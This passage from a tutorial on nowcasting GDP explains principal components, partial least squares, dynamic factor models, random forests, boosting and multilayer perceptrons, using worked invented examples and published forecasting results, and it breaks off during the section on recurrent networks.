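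The sparse-group lasso's lead is harder to interpret because only that method used the smooth curves, while ridge, the elastic net and the lasso all had a separate column for each month. In simulations with 50 quarters of data, Babii and colleagues found that an ordinary lasso did much better with the smooth curves than without them, and that the group penalty improved the results further. Some of the lead in the table, perhaps most of it, may therefore come from the curves, which a forecaster could also combine with ridge.

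The extra series helped most during the financial crisis. One month before the end of the quarter, they lowered the ratio from 0.73 to 0.67, close to the median professional forecaster's 0.64, but two months before the end they raised it from 0.74 to 0.78. Leaving out the crisis slightly weakens the overall advantage over the New York Fed, and the probability of such a large lead arising by chance rises from 4.2% to 5.6%. The method kept many of the macroeconomic series, which tend to move together, but only a few of the news topics. For US GDP, whether few or many series are useful therefore seems to depend on the kind of indicator.

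## Compressing the indicators: principal component regression and partial least squares

Ridge and the lasso keep each indicator as a separate column and limit the size of the coefficients. Dimensionality reduction instead replaces the indicators with a few weighted sums of them, called components. The forecaster then regresses GDP growth on the components by ordinary least squares. Five components need only six coefficients, counting the constant, even if they summarise 120 indicators. Two common methods are principal component regression, which sets the weights using only the indicators, and partial least squares, which also uses GDP.

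### Principal components step by step

A forecaster builds a principal component regression in four steps:

1. Standardise the indicators, as for penalised regression.
2. Find the weights that give the weighted sum of the indicators the largest possible variance. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. This sum is the first principal component.
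3. Find the sum with the next largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
4. Keep the first few components and regress GDP growth on them.

The weights v of each component solve Sv = dv, where S is the matrix of correlations between the indicators and d is the component's variance. The variances of all the components add up to the number of indicators.

With two indicators whose correlation r is positive, the first component is their sum divided by √2, with a variance of 1 + r. The second is their difference divided by √2, with a variance of 1 − r. In the earlier invented example of a survey and industrial production, r is 0.993, so the variances are 1.993 and 0.007. The least-squares nowcast for quarter 4 splits into a part from each component (in per cent, with small rounding differences):

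| Part of the nowcast | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in quarters 1 to 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| First component (sum) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second component (difference) | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Least-squares nowcast | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Nowcast without the second component | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The difference between the two indicators makes up 0.3% of their total variance but caused nearly all of the instability. Dropping this difference cuts the effect of the revision from 0.5 points to 0.04, about as much as the penalties did.

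### When the largest movement has nothing to do with GDP

The first component is the largest common movement in the indicators, and GDP plays no part in choosing it. Suppose a dataset has 50 price series, 30 interest rates and 20 measures of activity such as production and sales. Within each group every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and the groups are uncorrelated with one another. A group of m series then yields a component with a variance of 1 + 0.5(m − 1):

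| Component | Variance | Related to growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 25.5 | no |
| Interest rates | 15.5 | no |
| Activity | 10.5 | yes |

A forecaster who keeps two components captures 41% of the variance of the indicators but learns nothing about growth. Keeping a third component would solve the problem in this example, as would collecting 40 more activity series, which would raise the variance of the activity component to 30.5 and rank it first. The ranking therefore depends on which series the forecaster collects, and many of the available series are prices because statistical agencies publish them in great detail.

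Groen and Kapetanios (2008), in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, raise two further objections to principal components. Principal components summarise what the indicators have in common, but part of GDP may depend on what is peculiar to one of them. A port strike that cuts exports lowers GDP directly, even if no other series moves. The common movements may also be weak. If each indicator's link to the common factor is weak enough, adding more indicators doesn't help separate the factor from noise, and principal components fail to recover it even with unlimited data.

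More indicators can make the components worse. In *A Medium-N Approach to Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Cubadda and Guardabascio cite empirical work in which methods of this kind did best with 20 to 50 predictors, while many datasets contain a hundred or more.

### Partial least squares

Partial least squares chooses the component with the largest covariance with growth. Let cᵢ be the covariance between standardised indicator i and growth. A component with weights w₁ to wₖ then has a covariance with growth of

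w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ.

The forecaster maximises this sum while keeping w₁² + … + wₖ² equal to one. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for that condition, the function to maximise is Σwᵢcᵢ − ½μ(Σwᵢ² − 1). Its derivative with respect to wᵢ is cᵢ − μwᵢ, which is zero when wᵢ = cᵢ/μ. The best weights are therefore proportional to the covariances. If three indicators have covariances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and the component's covariance with growth is 0.5, compared with 0.40 for equal weights of 0.58.

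In the dataset of prices, interest rates and activity, the first component would put equal weight on the 20 activity series and none on the other 80 if the forecaster knew the true covariances. To add a second component, the forecaster regresses growth on the first and repeats the procedure with the errors from that regression in place of growth.

Because the covariances are estimated from a short history, the weights also pick up noise. Suppose 100 uncorrelated indicators and growth, all standardised, are observed over 100 quarters. Ten of the indicators have a true correlation of 0.2 with growth and the other 90 have none. Each estimated correlation has a sampling error of about 0.1. In a new quarter, the ten useful indicators contribute about 10 × (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.5 to the component's variance, and the 90 useless ones contribute about 90 × 0.1² = 0.9. Nearly two thirds of the component's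 variance therefore comes from indicators unrelated to growth. This doesn't show in the quarters used for estimation, because the chance correlations improve the fit there.

Each additional component fits more of the remaining variation, including noise, and with as many components as indicators the method becomes least squares. The number of components is therefore a hyperparameter, which the forecaster can choose by the same kinds of validation as a penalty. Principal components are safer in that their weights don't depend on GDP, so a forecaster can estimate them from 300 months of indicators instead of 100 quarters.

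Partial least squares still favours large movements to some extent. It maximises covariance with growth, which is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so a large movement with a weak link to growth can outweigh a small one with a strong link.

### Why ridge and principal components forecast alike

Ridge can also be described in terms of components, because turning the indicators into components changes neither the fit nor the sum of squared coefficients. It gives the same nowcast whether the forecaster enters the indicators or all of their components. The components are uncorrelated, so ridge shrinks each coefficient separately, as it does with uncorrelated indicators. Changing a component's coefficient affects the fit in proportion to the component's variance d, so ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by d/(d + λ₂) instead of 1/(1 + λ₂). Ridge therefore barely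 shrinks the coefficients of components with a large variance and shrinks those of components with a small variance almost to zero.

Principal component regression has factors too, but they are all one or zero. For three components with variances of 100, 10 and 1 and a ridge penalty of 10, the factors are:

| Method | Variance 100 | Variance 10 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
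| Ridge | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Regression on two principal components | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the three components contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 points to the least-squares nowcast, ridge reduces the total from 0.80 to 0.56 points and principal component regression reduces it to 0.70. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat the middle component. When one or two components have much larger variances than all the others, few components have intermediate variances, so the two nowcasts should be close.

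The factors in partial least squares depend on GDP, so they are not fixed. With one component, each factor is proportional to the variance d, and the regression on GDP sets the scale. If the three least-squares coefficients are equal, the factors are 1.01, 0.10 and 0.01, so the method relies almost entirely on the first principal component. If the first coefficient is zero, the factors for the other two become 1.01 and 0.10. Partial least squares then gives the most weight to the largest movement related to growth, which neither ridge nor principal component regression can do.

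De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, tested how similar the forecasts are in practice. They used 131 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003 to forecast the growth of industrial production over the following twelve months, re-estimating each model on the latest ten years. The benchmark was a random walk with drift in the level of production, which predicts average growth. These are the ratios of mean squared errors, for settings that did well:

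| Method | 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 | Correlation with the 10-component forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 principal components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 | – |
| Ridge | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Lasso, 10 indicators | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.85 |

Ridge and principal components were about equally accurate, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.93. De Mol and colleagues attribute this to a few dominant components in the data. The lasso had similar accuracy. When indicators are highly correlated, a few of them can capture their common movement, but the ones the lasso selected changed over time. After 1985, none of the three methods beat a forecast of average growth.

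The same study shows that the ridge penalty can increase as indicators are added, if the new ones share the existing common movements. The variances of the main components then grow in proportion to the number of indicators, so a larger penalty removes more noise without shrinking those components much. De Mol and colleagues got accurate forecasts over a wide range of penalties, which makes ridge less sensitive to its setting than a rule that keeps or drops whole components.

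Both methods do badly if growth depends on a component with a small variance. Stock and Watson (2012), in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, looked for such cases in quarterly US data. They forecast 143 series, including 16 from the GDP accounts, one to four quarters ahead over 1985–2008. Their benchmark was a regression on the first five principal components. They compared it with least squares on 50 components and with several methods that shrink each of the 50 coefficients according to how strongly its component predicted the target in the past.

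For the GDP series one quarter ahead, least squares on 50 components had a median RMSFE ratio of 1.11 relative to the five-component forecast. The best shrinkage method, which averages over many models, had a ratio of 1.03. The later components therefore added more noise than information, even when shrinkage gave them weight only where past data supported it. The five-component forecast was itself only slightly better than an autoregression, whose ratio was also 1.03. These forecasts were for future quarters in a calm period, so the gains from indicators and the differences between methods may both be larger in nowcasting.

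### Partial least squares in seven economies

If most of the useful information is in the main components, using GDP to choose them should make little difference. Assunção and Fernandes (2024), in *The Surprising Robustness of Partial Least Squares*, found a larger advantage than this suggests. They used data from 2000 to 2023 for Portugal, the euro area, its four largest economies and the United States. They fitted each model to 59 quarters, predicted growth in the next, moved the window forward by one quarter and repeated this for the 36 quarters from 2015 to 2023. Portugal had 14 indicators, the euro area four, the United States six and the other countries seven. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points of quarterly growth, were:

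| Method | Portugal | Euro area | Germany | France | Italy | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Least squares | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Ridge | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Lasso | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Partial least squares, 1 component | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
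| Partial least squares, 2 components | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Partial least squares, 3 components | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Using one component gave the smallest error everywhere except in the United States. Its error was lower than ridge's by 0.09 points in Spain and 0.07 in France, but by only 0.01 in Portugal, where the RMSFEs were 0.96 and 0.97. Adding a second component made the European results worse, which Assunção and Fernandes attribute to overfitting in Portugal's case.

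The coefficients for Portugal suggest why a single component was robust. In the last window, least squares gave the change in the unemployment rate a coefficient of +0.72, so rising unemployment raised the growth estimate, and gave imports a coefficient of −0.10. The one-component model gave them coefficients of −0.11 and +0.04. In that model, each indicator's coefficient has the same sign as its covariance with growth, so two indicators that both rise with growth cannot have opposite signs, as the survey and production did under least squares. This helps in a slump, when nearly everything falls at once and past differences between indicators are a poor guide.

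The advantage of partial least squares came mostly from the years after 2019. From 2015 to 2019, least squares, the lasso, ridge and partial least squares had similar errors in Portugal, and partial least squares was the worst of the four in France and the euro area. The overall ranking therefore depends largely on 16 quarters that include the pandemic, and Assunção and Fernandes report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. Choosing one component for Europe and two for the United States after seeing the errors would also introduce look-ahead bias.

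The study also doesn't show how partial least squares performs with a ragged edge, because the models used revised data for all three months of the quarter. The researchers limited extreme values with a filter that compares each quarter with the nine before it and the nine after it. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have had the later quarters, but the researchers report similar results without the filter. The models used only four to fourteen hand-picked indicators, which left few useless ones for partial least squares to fit by chance, so the results may not carry over to a dataset of 120.

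### The dynamic factor model

Both kinds of component need a complete row of indicators for the quarter, and real datasets have gaps. A forecaster can fill the gaps with separate forecasts, as in a bridge equation, or use a model that allows for them. The dynamic factor model does the second. With one factor, it has two equations:

xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

fₜ = afₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here xᵢₜ is indicator i in month t, and fₜ is an unobserved factor, roughly the state of the business cycle. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the indicator responds to the factor, and eᵢₜ is the movement specific to that indicator. In the second equation, a measures how much of the factor carries over from one month to the next, and uₜ is the new shock. GDP is another series that depends on the factor, but it has a value only every third month.

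Many versions have several factors. *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) describes the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's model as having four. One affects all the series, and another affects only surveys, which come out earlier than most official statistics.

The forecaster estimates the factor with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates an estimate of something unobserved as new data come in. Suppose last month's factor estimate was 1.0 with an error variance of 0.25, a is 0.8, and the shocks have a variance of 0.34. Before any data for this month arrive, the predicted factor is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, and its error variance is 0.8² × 0.25 + 0.34 = 0.5.

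A survey with a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5 then comes in at −0.2. The model had predicted 0.8, so the surprise is −1.0. The filter multiplies the surprise by a gain, which for a loading of 1 is

gain = error variance of the prediction / (error variance of the prediction + noise variance of the indicator).

The gain is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the factor estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and its error variance halves to 0.25. Industrial production hasn't been published yet, so the update omits its equation, and the model forecasts production as its loading times 0.3. Two weeks later, production comes in at 0.9. With a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the surprise is 0.6 and the gain is again 0.5, so the estimate rises to 0.6.

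A missing release therefore needs no special treatment, and a noisy indicator automatically gets a small gain. The forecaster can also attribute each change in the nowcast to a release. If a one-unit rise in this month's factor adds 0.2 points to the nowcast of quarterly growth, the survey lowered the nowcast by 0.1 points and production raised it by 0.06, ignoring small revisions to the factor in other months.

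The loadings and variances are unknown too. A common way to estimate them is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts from principal components. It then alternates between estimating the factors with the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters with the current factors, until neither changes much. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Dynamic Factor Models with Incomplete Data* (2022) extends this approach to datasets with many series and any pattern of gaps, including series that start in different years.

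Unlike principal component regression, a dynamic factor model uses past months to estimate the current factor and gives noisier indicators less weight. But the forecaster has to specify how the factor and the noise behave over time, and a wrong assumption can make the nowcast worse. Both methods have the weakness that GDP is only one series among dozens, so the factors mostly reflect what the other indicators have in common.

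Principal components and dynamic factor models give similar estimates of the factor when there are many indicators and few gaps, because averaging across the indicators removes most of the noise in both. *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Principal Components* (Higgins, 2026) estimated a principal component from US activity data, mixing monthly series with weekly or daily ones. The component closely resembled the dynamic factor that GDPNow uses to forecast the source data for GDP. Higgins could also approximate the component well using only the series that would still be published during a widespread government shutdown, like the one that delayed GDP data in 2025. However, a good approximation of the component doesn't guarantee an equally accurate nowcast of GDP.

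### Which additions to a factor model help

Economists have added many features to the basic dynamic factor model, usually testing one at a time against a single benchmark. García-Albán and González-Astudillo (2026), in *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models*, which the Federal Reserve Board published in October 2026, tested four together:

- Dynamic heterogeneity lets each indicator depend on last month's factor as well as this month's, since some series lead the business cycle and others lag behind it.
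- Stochastic volatility lets the size of the shocks change over time.
- Time-varying long-run growth lets the trend in GDP drift.
- An outlier adjustment allows for occasional extreme observations.

Each of the four features can be on or off, which gives 16 models. For any one feature, the 16 models form eight pairs that differ only in that feature, and the average difference within the pairs measures what it contributes. The researchers ran all 16 on 25 US series in a pseudo-real-time test, with seven nowcasts for each quarter from 2015 to 2024. To measure uncertainty, they resampled whole quarters, because errors in the seven nowcasts for a quarter tend to be correlated.

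Dynamic heterogeneity helped most clearly. It lowered squared error by 16.8% on average, or RMSFE by about 9%, and reduced the error of the whole predicted distribution of growth by 7.6%. Time-varying long-run growth lowered squared error by 13.3%, mainly after the pandemic, but this estimate is very uncertain. It also made predictions of unusually low growth 3 to 4% worse. Stochastic volatility seemed to help before the pandemic, but the evidence for this is weaker.

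Overall, the outlier adjustment improved neither the nowcasts nor the predicted distributions. It had no clear benefit for either even during the pandemic, the kind of episode that motivated it. It appeared to improve predictions of unusually high growth by more than 20%, but these estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

All 16 models are dynamic factor models, so the study does not provide a ranking against ridge or partial least squares. Its clearest result is still useful for those methods, because a forecaster can allow for leads and lags by adding earlier months of each indicator as extra columns. This leaves more columns to penalise or compress, whereas the factor model needs one extra loading per indicator.

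## Random forests and boosted trees

Penalised regressions, component methods and the dynamic factor model are all linear. A two-point fall in an indicator changes the nowcast twice as much as a one-point fall, whatever the other indicators show. Tree-based methods do not assume linearity. A regression tree sorts past quarters into groups with similar indicators, and its nowcast is the average growth of the group that the new quarter belongs to. A random forest averages the nowcasts of hundreds of such trees, while boosting builds trees one after another and adds up their predictions.

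### How a tree splits the data

In these eight invented quarters, the indicators are the growth of industrial production and of bank lending. All figures are in per cent.

| Quarter | Production | Lending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 7 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
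| 8 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −2.0 |

For each indicator, the algorithm tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values. Each threshold divides the quarters into two groups, and the algorithm adds up the squared differences between each quarter's growth and its group's average. It keeps the split with the smallest sum, then repeats the search within each group. The groups left at the end are the leaves.

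Here there are six possible first splits. The sum of squares is 8.28 before any split. Splitting production at zero lowers it to 5.16 and splitting lending at zero lowers it to 5.64, while the other four splits leave it above 6. The tree therefore separates quarters 1 to 4 from quarters 5 to 8. Within the second group, splitting lending at zero lowers the sum from 5.13 to 0.51. If the tree stops there, it has three leaves:

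- Production rising: 0.83% (quarters 1 to 4)
- Production falling, lending rising: 0.65% (quarters 5 and 6)
- Both falling: −1.5% (quarters 7 and 8)

Least squares on the same data gives growth = 0.2 + 0.5 × production + 0.4 × lending. Its squared errors add up to 3.03, compared with 0.53 for the tree. In these data a fall in production or lending alone does little harm, but a fall in both means a slump. Statisticians call this an interaction. The linear model has to give a fall in production the same effect whatever lending does, so it predicts −0.3% for quarter 6, when growth was 0.7%, and only −0.9% for quarter 8. A forecaster could add the product of the two indicators as a third column, but 120 indicators would give 7,140 such products.

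A single tree is unstable because a revision to one quarter's data can change the first split, and with it every leaf below. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) notes that a single tree's predictions usually have high variance.

### From one tree to a forest

The random forest, which Breiman introduced in 2001, reduces this variance by averaging many different trees. Each tree is fitted to its own random sample of past quarters, drawn with replacement, so some quarters appear more than once and others not at all. Each split can use only a random subset of the indicators, typically a third of them. *Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest* (2023) points out that the forest's nowcast, a simple average over all the trees, is an equally weighted forecast combination.

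Suppose production falls by 1.5% and lending by 1.0% in a new quarter, and the forest has three trees. The first tree's sample includes quarters 7 and 8, so the tree predicts −1.5%. The second tree's sample includes quarter 8 but not quarter 7, so it predicts −2.0%. The third tree's sample includes neither, so the tree groups the new quarter with quarters 5 and 6 and predicts 0.65%. The forest's nowcast is the average, −0.95%.

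If each tree's nowcast has variance s² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/B.

If a forest averages 500 trees whose nowcasts each have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the forest's nowcast has a standard deviation of 0.42 points when the correlation between trees is 0.5, and 0.27 points when it is 0.2. Growing more trees would barely lower either figure, because averaging 500 trees already removes nearly all the variance that the trees don't share. Choosing indicators at random lowers the correlation because it keeps the trees from all starting with the same split.

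### Why forests need little tuning

Trees in a forest usually grow until each leaf holds only a few quarters of data, so each tree overfits. Goulet Coulombe (2020) explains in *To Bag is to Prune* that this does little harm because the algorithm never changes earlier splits, so later splits that fit noise leave the useful ones intact.

Suppose the differences in growth among quarters 1 to 4 are pure noise. A fully grown tree separates all four, so its prediction for a new quarter with rising production is the growth of whichever one its last splits happen to group with the new quarter. Over hundreds of random trees, each of the four is used about equally often. The average prediction is then 0.83%, the same as if the trees had stopped splitting earlier. Unnecessary columns do more harm in least squares, because they also change the coefficients of the useful ones.

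The noise averages out only for new quarters, so a forest fits past quarters far better than it nowcasts new ones.

The argument is exact only if the trees differ as much as they would if each were grown on a separate history, but real trees share one short history. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In simulations, *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests* (2016) found that limiting the number of leaves gave about the same accuracy as a standard forest, provided the limit was well chosen. *Alpha-Trimming* (2024) cut trees back most where the signal was weak relative to the noise. Across 46 datasets, this often lowered the squared error significantly and never raised it significantly. Quarterly GDP has a weak signal, so leaf size may deserve more attention in nowcasting than the usual advice suggests. Attolico also warns in a review that tree ensembles without limits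 on depth and leaf size can overfit rare episodes.

The share of indicators eligible at each split seems to matter less. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, varied it from 10% to 50% on quarterly US data and got nearly identical results. Macroeconomic indicators have many close substitutes. If any of 20 labour market series would work for a split and each has a one-in-three chance of being eligible, the chance that none is eligible is about 0.03%.

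The choice of inputs made a larger difference. When forecasting US GDP one quarter ahead, a plain forest on raw data had an RMSFE 0.94 times that of an autoregression. Adding common factors and weighted averages of each series' recent quarters lowered the ratio to 0.86. Without these averages, a tree may use several splits on separate months or quarters of the same indicator.

### Boosting

Boosting grows trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. In the example, it might start from average growth, 0.2%, which leaves an average error of −1.7 points in quarters 7 and 8. A tree with the three leaves above predicts this error, but boosting adds only a fraction of the prediction, called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the nowcast for a quarter in which both indicators fall moves from 0.2% to 0.03%. If later trees split in the same places, the nowcast reaches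 −0.9% after 10 trees and −1.49% after 50.

Forests reduce the variance of deep trees, which have little bias, while boosting reduces the bias of shallow trees, which have little variance. Adding trees doesn't make a forest overfit, but it eventually makes a boosted model fit noise, so the forecaster has to choose the number of trees as well as the learning rate and the depth. Depth matters because trees with only one split add up separate effects of production and lending, so they miss the interaction between the two, as the linear model does.

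A hundred quarters of data are not many for tuning three settings of a boosted model. One alternative is to average many overfitted boosted models, each fitted to a random sample of the data. In *To Bag is to Prune*, Goulet Coulombe found this at least about as accurate as boosting with a tuned stopping point.

### No nowcast beyond past experience

A leaf's average cannot be lower than the lowest growth rate in the leaf, and the average of many trees cannot be lower than the lowest prediction from any one tree. A forest's nowcast in the example therefore cannot fall below −2.0%, the growth rate in quarter 8. If production falls by 20% while lending is flat, the linear model's coefficient of 0.5 lowers its nowcast by 10 points, to −9.8%. The forest treats the quarter like any other with a large fall in production.

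In practice, the lowest forecast a forest can produce is higher still. If each leaf must hold at least three quarterly observations, and growth in the worst three quarters was −2.0%, −1.2% and −0.7%, a typical tree cannot predict anything below their average of −1.3%. Some trees are also trained without any data from the slump. If two of the 100 quarters in the history fall in the slump, about 13% of the random samples contain neither.

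Writing the nowcast as a weighted average of past growth rates also shows the limit. In the forest of three trees, quarter 8 has a weight of 1/2, and quarters 5, 6 and 7 have 1/6 each. These weights help explain a nowcast by identifying the past episodes behind it. In a forecast of personal income in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024), the five largest of 171 weights made up 47% of the total.

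Least squares also has such weights, as *LGB+* (2026) notes, but they can be negative or larger than one. For the 20% fall in production, least squares gives quarter 8 a weight of 2.6 and quarter 2 a weight of −2.4. A forest's weights are never negative and always add up to one, so its nowcast stays within the range of past growth. Boosting adds trees up instead of averaging them, so its nowcast can go somewhat outside that range. But like a forest's, it stops changing once an indicator passes the outermost split.

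The limit helps if the fall in production was a data error. For example, if GDP grew by 0.3%, the linear model is wrong by 10.1 percentage points and the forest by at most 2.3. But if GDP shrank by 10%, the linear model is wrong by 0.2 points and the forest by at least 8. The forest is similarly limited in predicting an unusually strong rebound.

### Linear models inside the leaves

One remedy is to put a regression in each leaf instead of an average. In the example, a tree could split lending at zero and regress growth on production in each half:

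- Lending rising: growth = 0.78 + 0.09 × production
- Lending falling: growth = −0.38 + 0.91 × production

With a single split, the squared errors total 0.26, half the total for the tree with three leaves. The model can extrapolate again. For a 20% fall in production, it predicts −1.0% if lending is rising and −18.6% if lending is falling. The second figure is almost twice as extreme as the linear model's and is based on four quarters of data.

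Goulet Coulombe's macroeconomic random forest averages many trees of this kind. The regression in each leaf contains only a few variables, such as the last two quarters of growth and two common factors, but the trees can split on hundreds. The algorithm chooses each split to minimise the squared errors of the two resulting regressions. To keep their coefficients stable, it adds a small ridge penalty and gives some weight to quarters just before and after those in the leaf.

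The linear part also saves data, because a plain tree can only approximate a straight line with a series of steps, and each step requires a split. In simulations where growth depended mainly on its own past, the macroeconomic forest did much better than plain forests, which did poorly. The macroeconomic forest was about as accurate as a plain one when its linear part consisted of two columns of random numbers.

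Goulet Coulombe then tested the method on 248 quarterly US series, forecasting one quarter ahead from 2003 to 2014. These are the RMSFE ratios against an autoregression:

| Method | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on past values and factors | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Plain forest, raw data | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Plain forest, better inputs | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Macroeconomic forest, past values | 0.93 | 0.90 |
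| Macroeconomic forest, past values and factors | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Macroeconomic forest, past values, GDP, interest rate and inflation | 1.20 | 1.24 |

For unemployment, the version with factors was clearly the most accurate, and it predicted the steep rise of 2008, which was outside the range of earlier data. For GDP, it only matched the plain forest with better inputs, and neither model's gain over the autoregression was statistically significant. Goulet Coulombe's explanation is that past growth adds little once the constant can differ between recessions and expansions, which a plain forest already allows. The last row shows that a badly chosen linear part can make forecasts less accurate.

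*LGB+* applies the same remedy to boosting by combining boosted trees with linear terms. Commercial forecasters have also adopted it. Denev (2025), in *AI for Time Series*, describes a "linear random forest" for predicting inflation.

### Forests in the pandemic

The 2020 recession tested the extrapolation limit on real data. In *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) forecast 12 monthly UK series one to three months ahead. The series included employment and industrial production but not GDP. They used 112 UK and 19 US indicators, with data starting in 1998, and re-estimated every model each month from 2008 to late 2020.

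Hours worked and employment show the two sides of the limit. Hours fell and recovered by unprecedented amounts, while government support kept employment fairly stable. The table gives ratios of mean squared errors against an autoregression, one month ahead:

| Method | Hours, 2008–2019 | Hours, 2008–2020 | Employment, 2008–2019 | Employment, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.96 | 1.66 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
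| Lasso | 0.96 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Boosted trees | 0.92 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Macroeconomic forest, two past months | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Macroeconomic forest, two past months and two factors | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The plain forest had been one of the best methods for forecasting hours worked, but with nine months of 2020 included, it was worse than the autoregression. The macroeconomic forests, which can extrapolate, beat the autoregression by 21% and 28% in squared error, or about 11% and 15% in RMSFE. Ridge and the lasso can also extrapolate, but they did worse than the plain forest. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the macroeconomic forests' success to combining extrapolation with a stronger response to the previous months' hours during a recession.

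This advantage disappeared three months ahead, when the same two versions had ratios of 1.41 and 4.61 for hours, compared with 1.03 for the plain forest. None of the gains over the autoregression for hours was statistically significant, even one month ahead.

For employment, the limit kept the forest from predicting a collapse that never came, as many linear models did. Three months ahead, the lasso's ratio rose from 0.97 to 1.97 when the test included 2020, while the plain forest's rose only from 0.84 to 0.86. GDP in a lockdown probably behaves more like hours worked than like employment, since a worker on paid leave still counts as employed but produces nothing.

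Most models also wrongly predicted a large fall in the housing component of the retail price index in 2020. They did so because the only recession in the training data was that of 2008–2009, when the index fell along with economic activity. In 2020 the index barely dipped. One month ahead, the ratios for 2020 alone were 59 for ridge, 9.8 for the plain forest and 1.4 for boosted trees. The macroeconomic forest with six past months of the index in its leaves had the best ratio, 0.54, and the version with two factors had the worst, 106. The factors carried the collapse in activity into the forecast, and the linear part let the forecast go far beyond anything in the data.

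These ratios look so extreme partly because the autoregression was almost exactly right in 2020. Over the whole period from 2008, the plain forest's ratio was 0.87 and the two-factor version's was 1.40. The choice between a plain forest and one with linear leaves therefore depends heavily on which variables go into the leaves. A history with one recession offers little evidence for making it.

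## Neural networks: the multilayer perceptron and the gated recurrent unit

A random forest's nowcast moves in steps and stays within the range of past growth. Neural networks can capture the same interactions between indicators without these limits. They combine many simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. But a network usually has far more weights than there are quarters of GDP data, so forecasters need several ways to keep it from fitting noise.

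### The multilayer perceptron

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes a fixed list of inputs and passes them through one or more layers of hidden units. With k indicators and one layer of m units, the equations are:

hⱼ = f(wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₖxₖ + bⱼ) for each unit j from 1 to m

nowcast = v₁h₁ + … + vₘhₘ + c

Here x₁ to xₖ are the indicators, w and v are weights, and b and c are constants. The function f makes the network nonlinear. Without it, the network would be an ordinary linear regression, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Common choices for f are max(0, s), which replaces a negative sum s with zero, and tanh(s), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

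A single unit is enough for the eight invented quarters in which growth collapsed only when production and lending fell together:

h = max(0, −production − lending − 0.8)

nowcast = 0.77 − 1.42h

The unit is zero in the first six quarters, so the nowcast is 0.77%. In the last two quarters the unit is 1.6, and the nowcast is −1.5%. The squared errors add up to 0.57, close to 0.53 for the tree with three leaves and far below 3.03 for least squares. But if production fell by 20% while lending was flat, the nowcast would be about −26%, compared with −9.8% for least squares. With tanh instead of max(0, s), the nowcast would level off at a floor set by the weights.

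Software finds the weights by gradient descent. It starts from small random values and calculates how the squared error on past quarters would change with each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

With enough hidden units, a multilayer perceptron can approximate any continuous relationship, but it can also fit the noise in a hundred quarters of data. It does not model the order of observations in time. Each month of an indicator enters as a separate column, as in unrestricted MIDAS, and nothing links the weights for March to those for February.

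### The gated recurrent unit

A recurrent network reads the months in order and carries a state, a short list of numbers, from one month to the next. The simplest version, the Elman network, has the equation

hₜ = tanh(wxₜ + uhₜ₋₁ + b),

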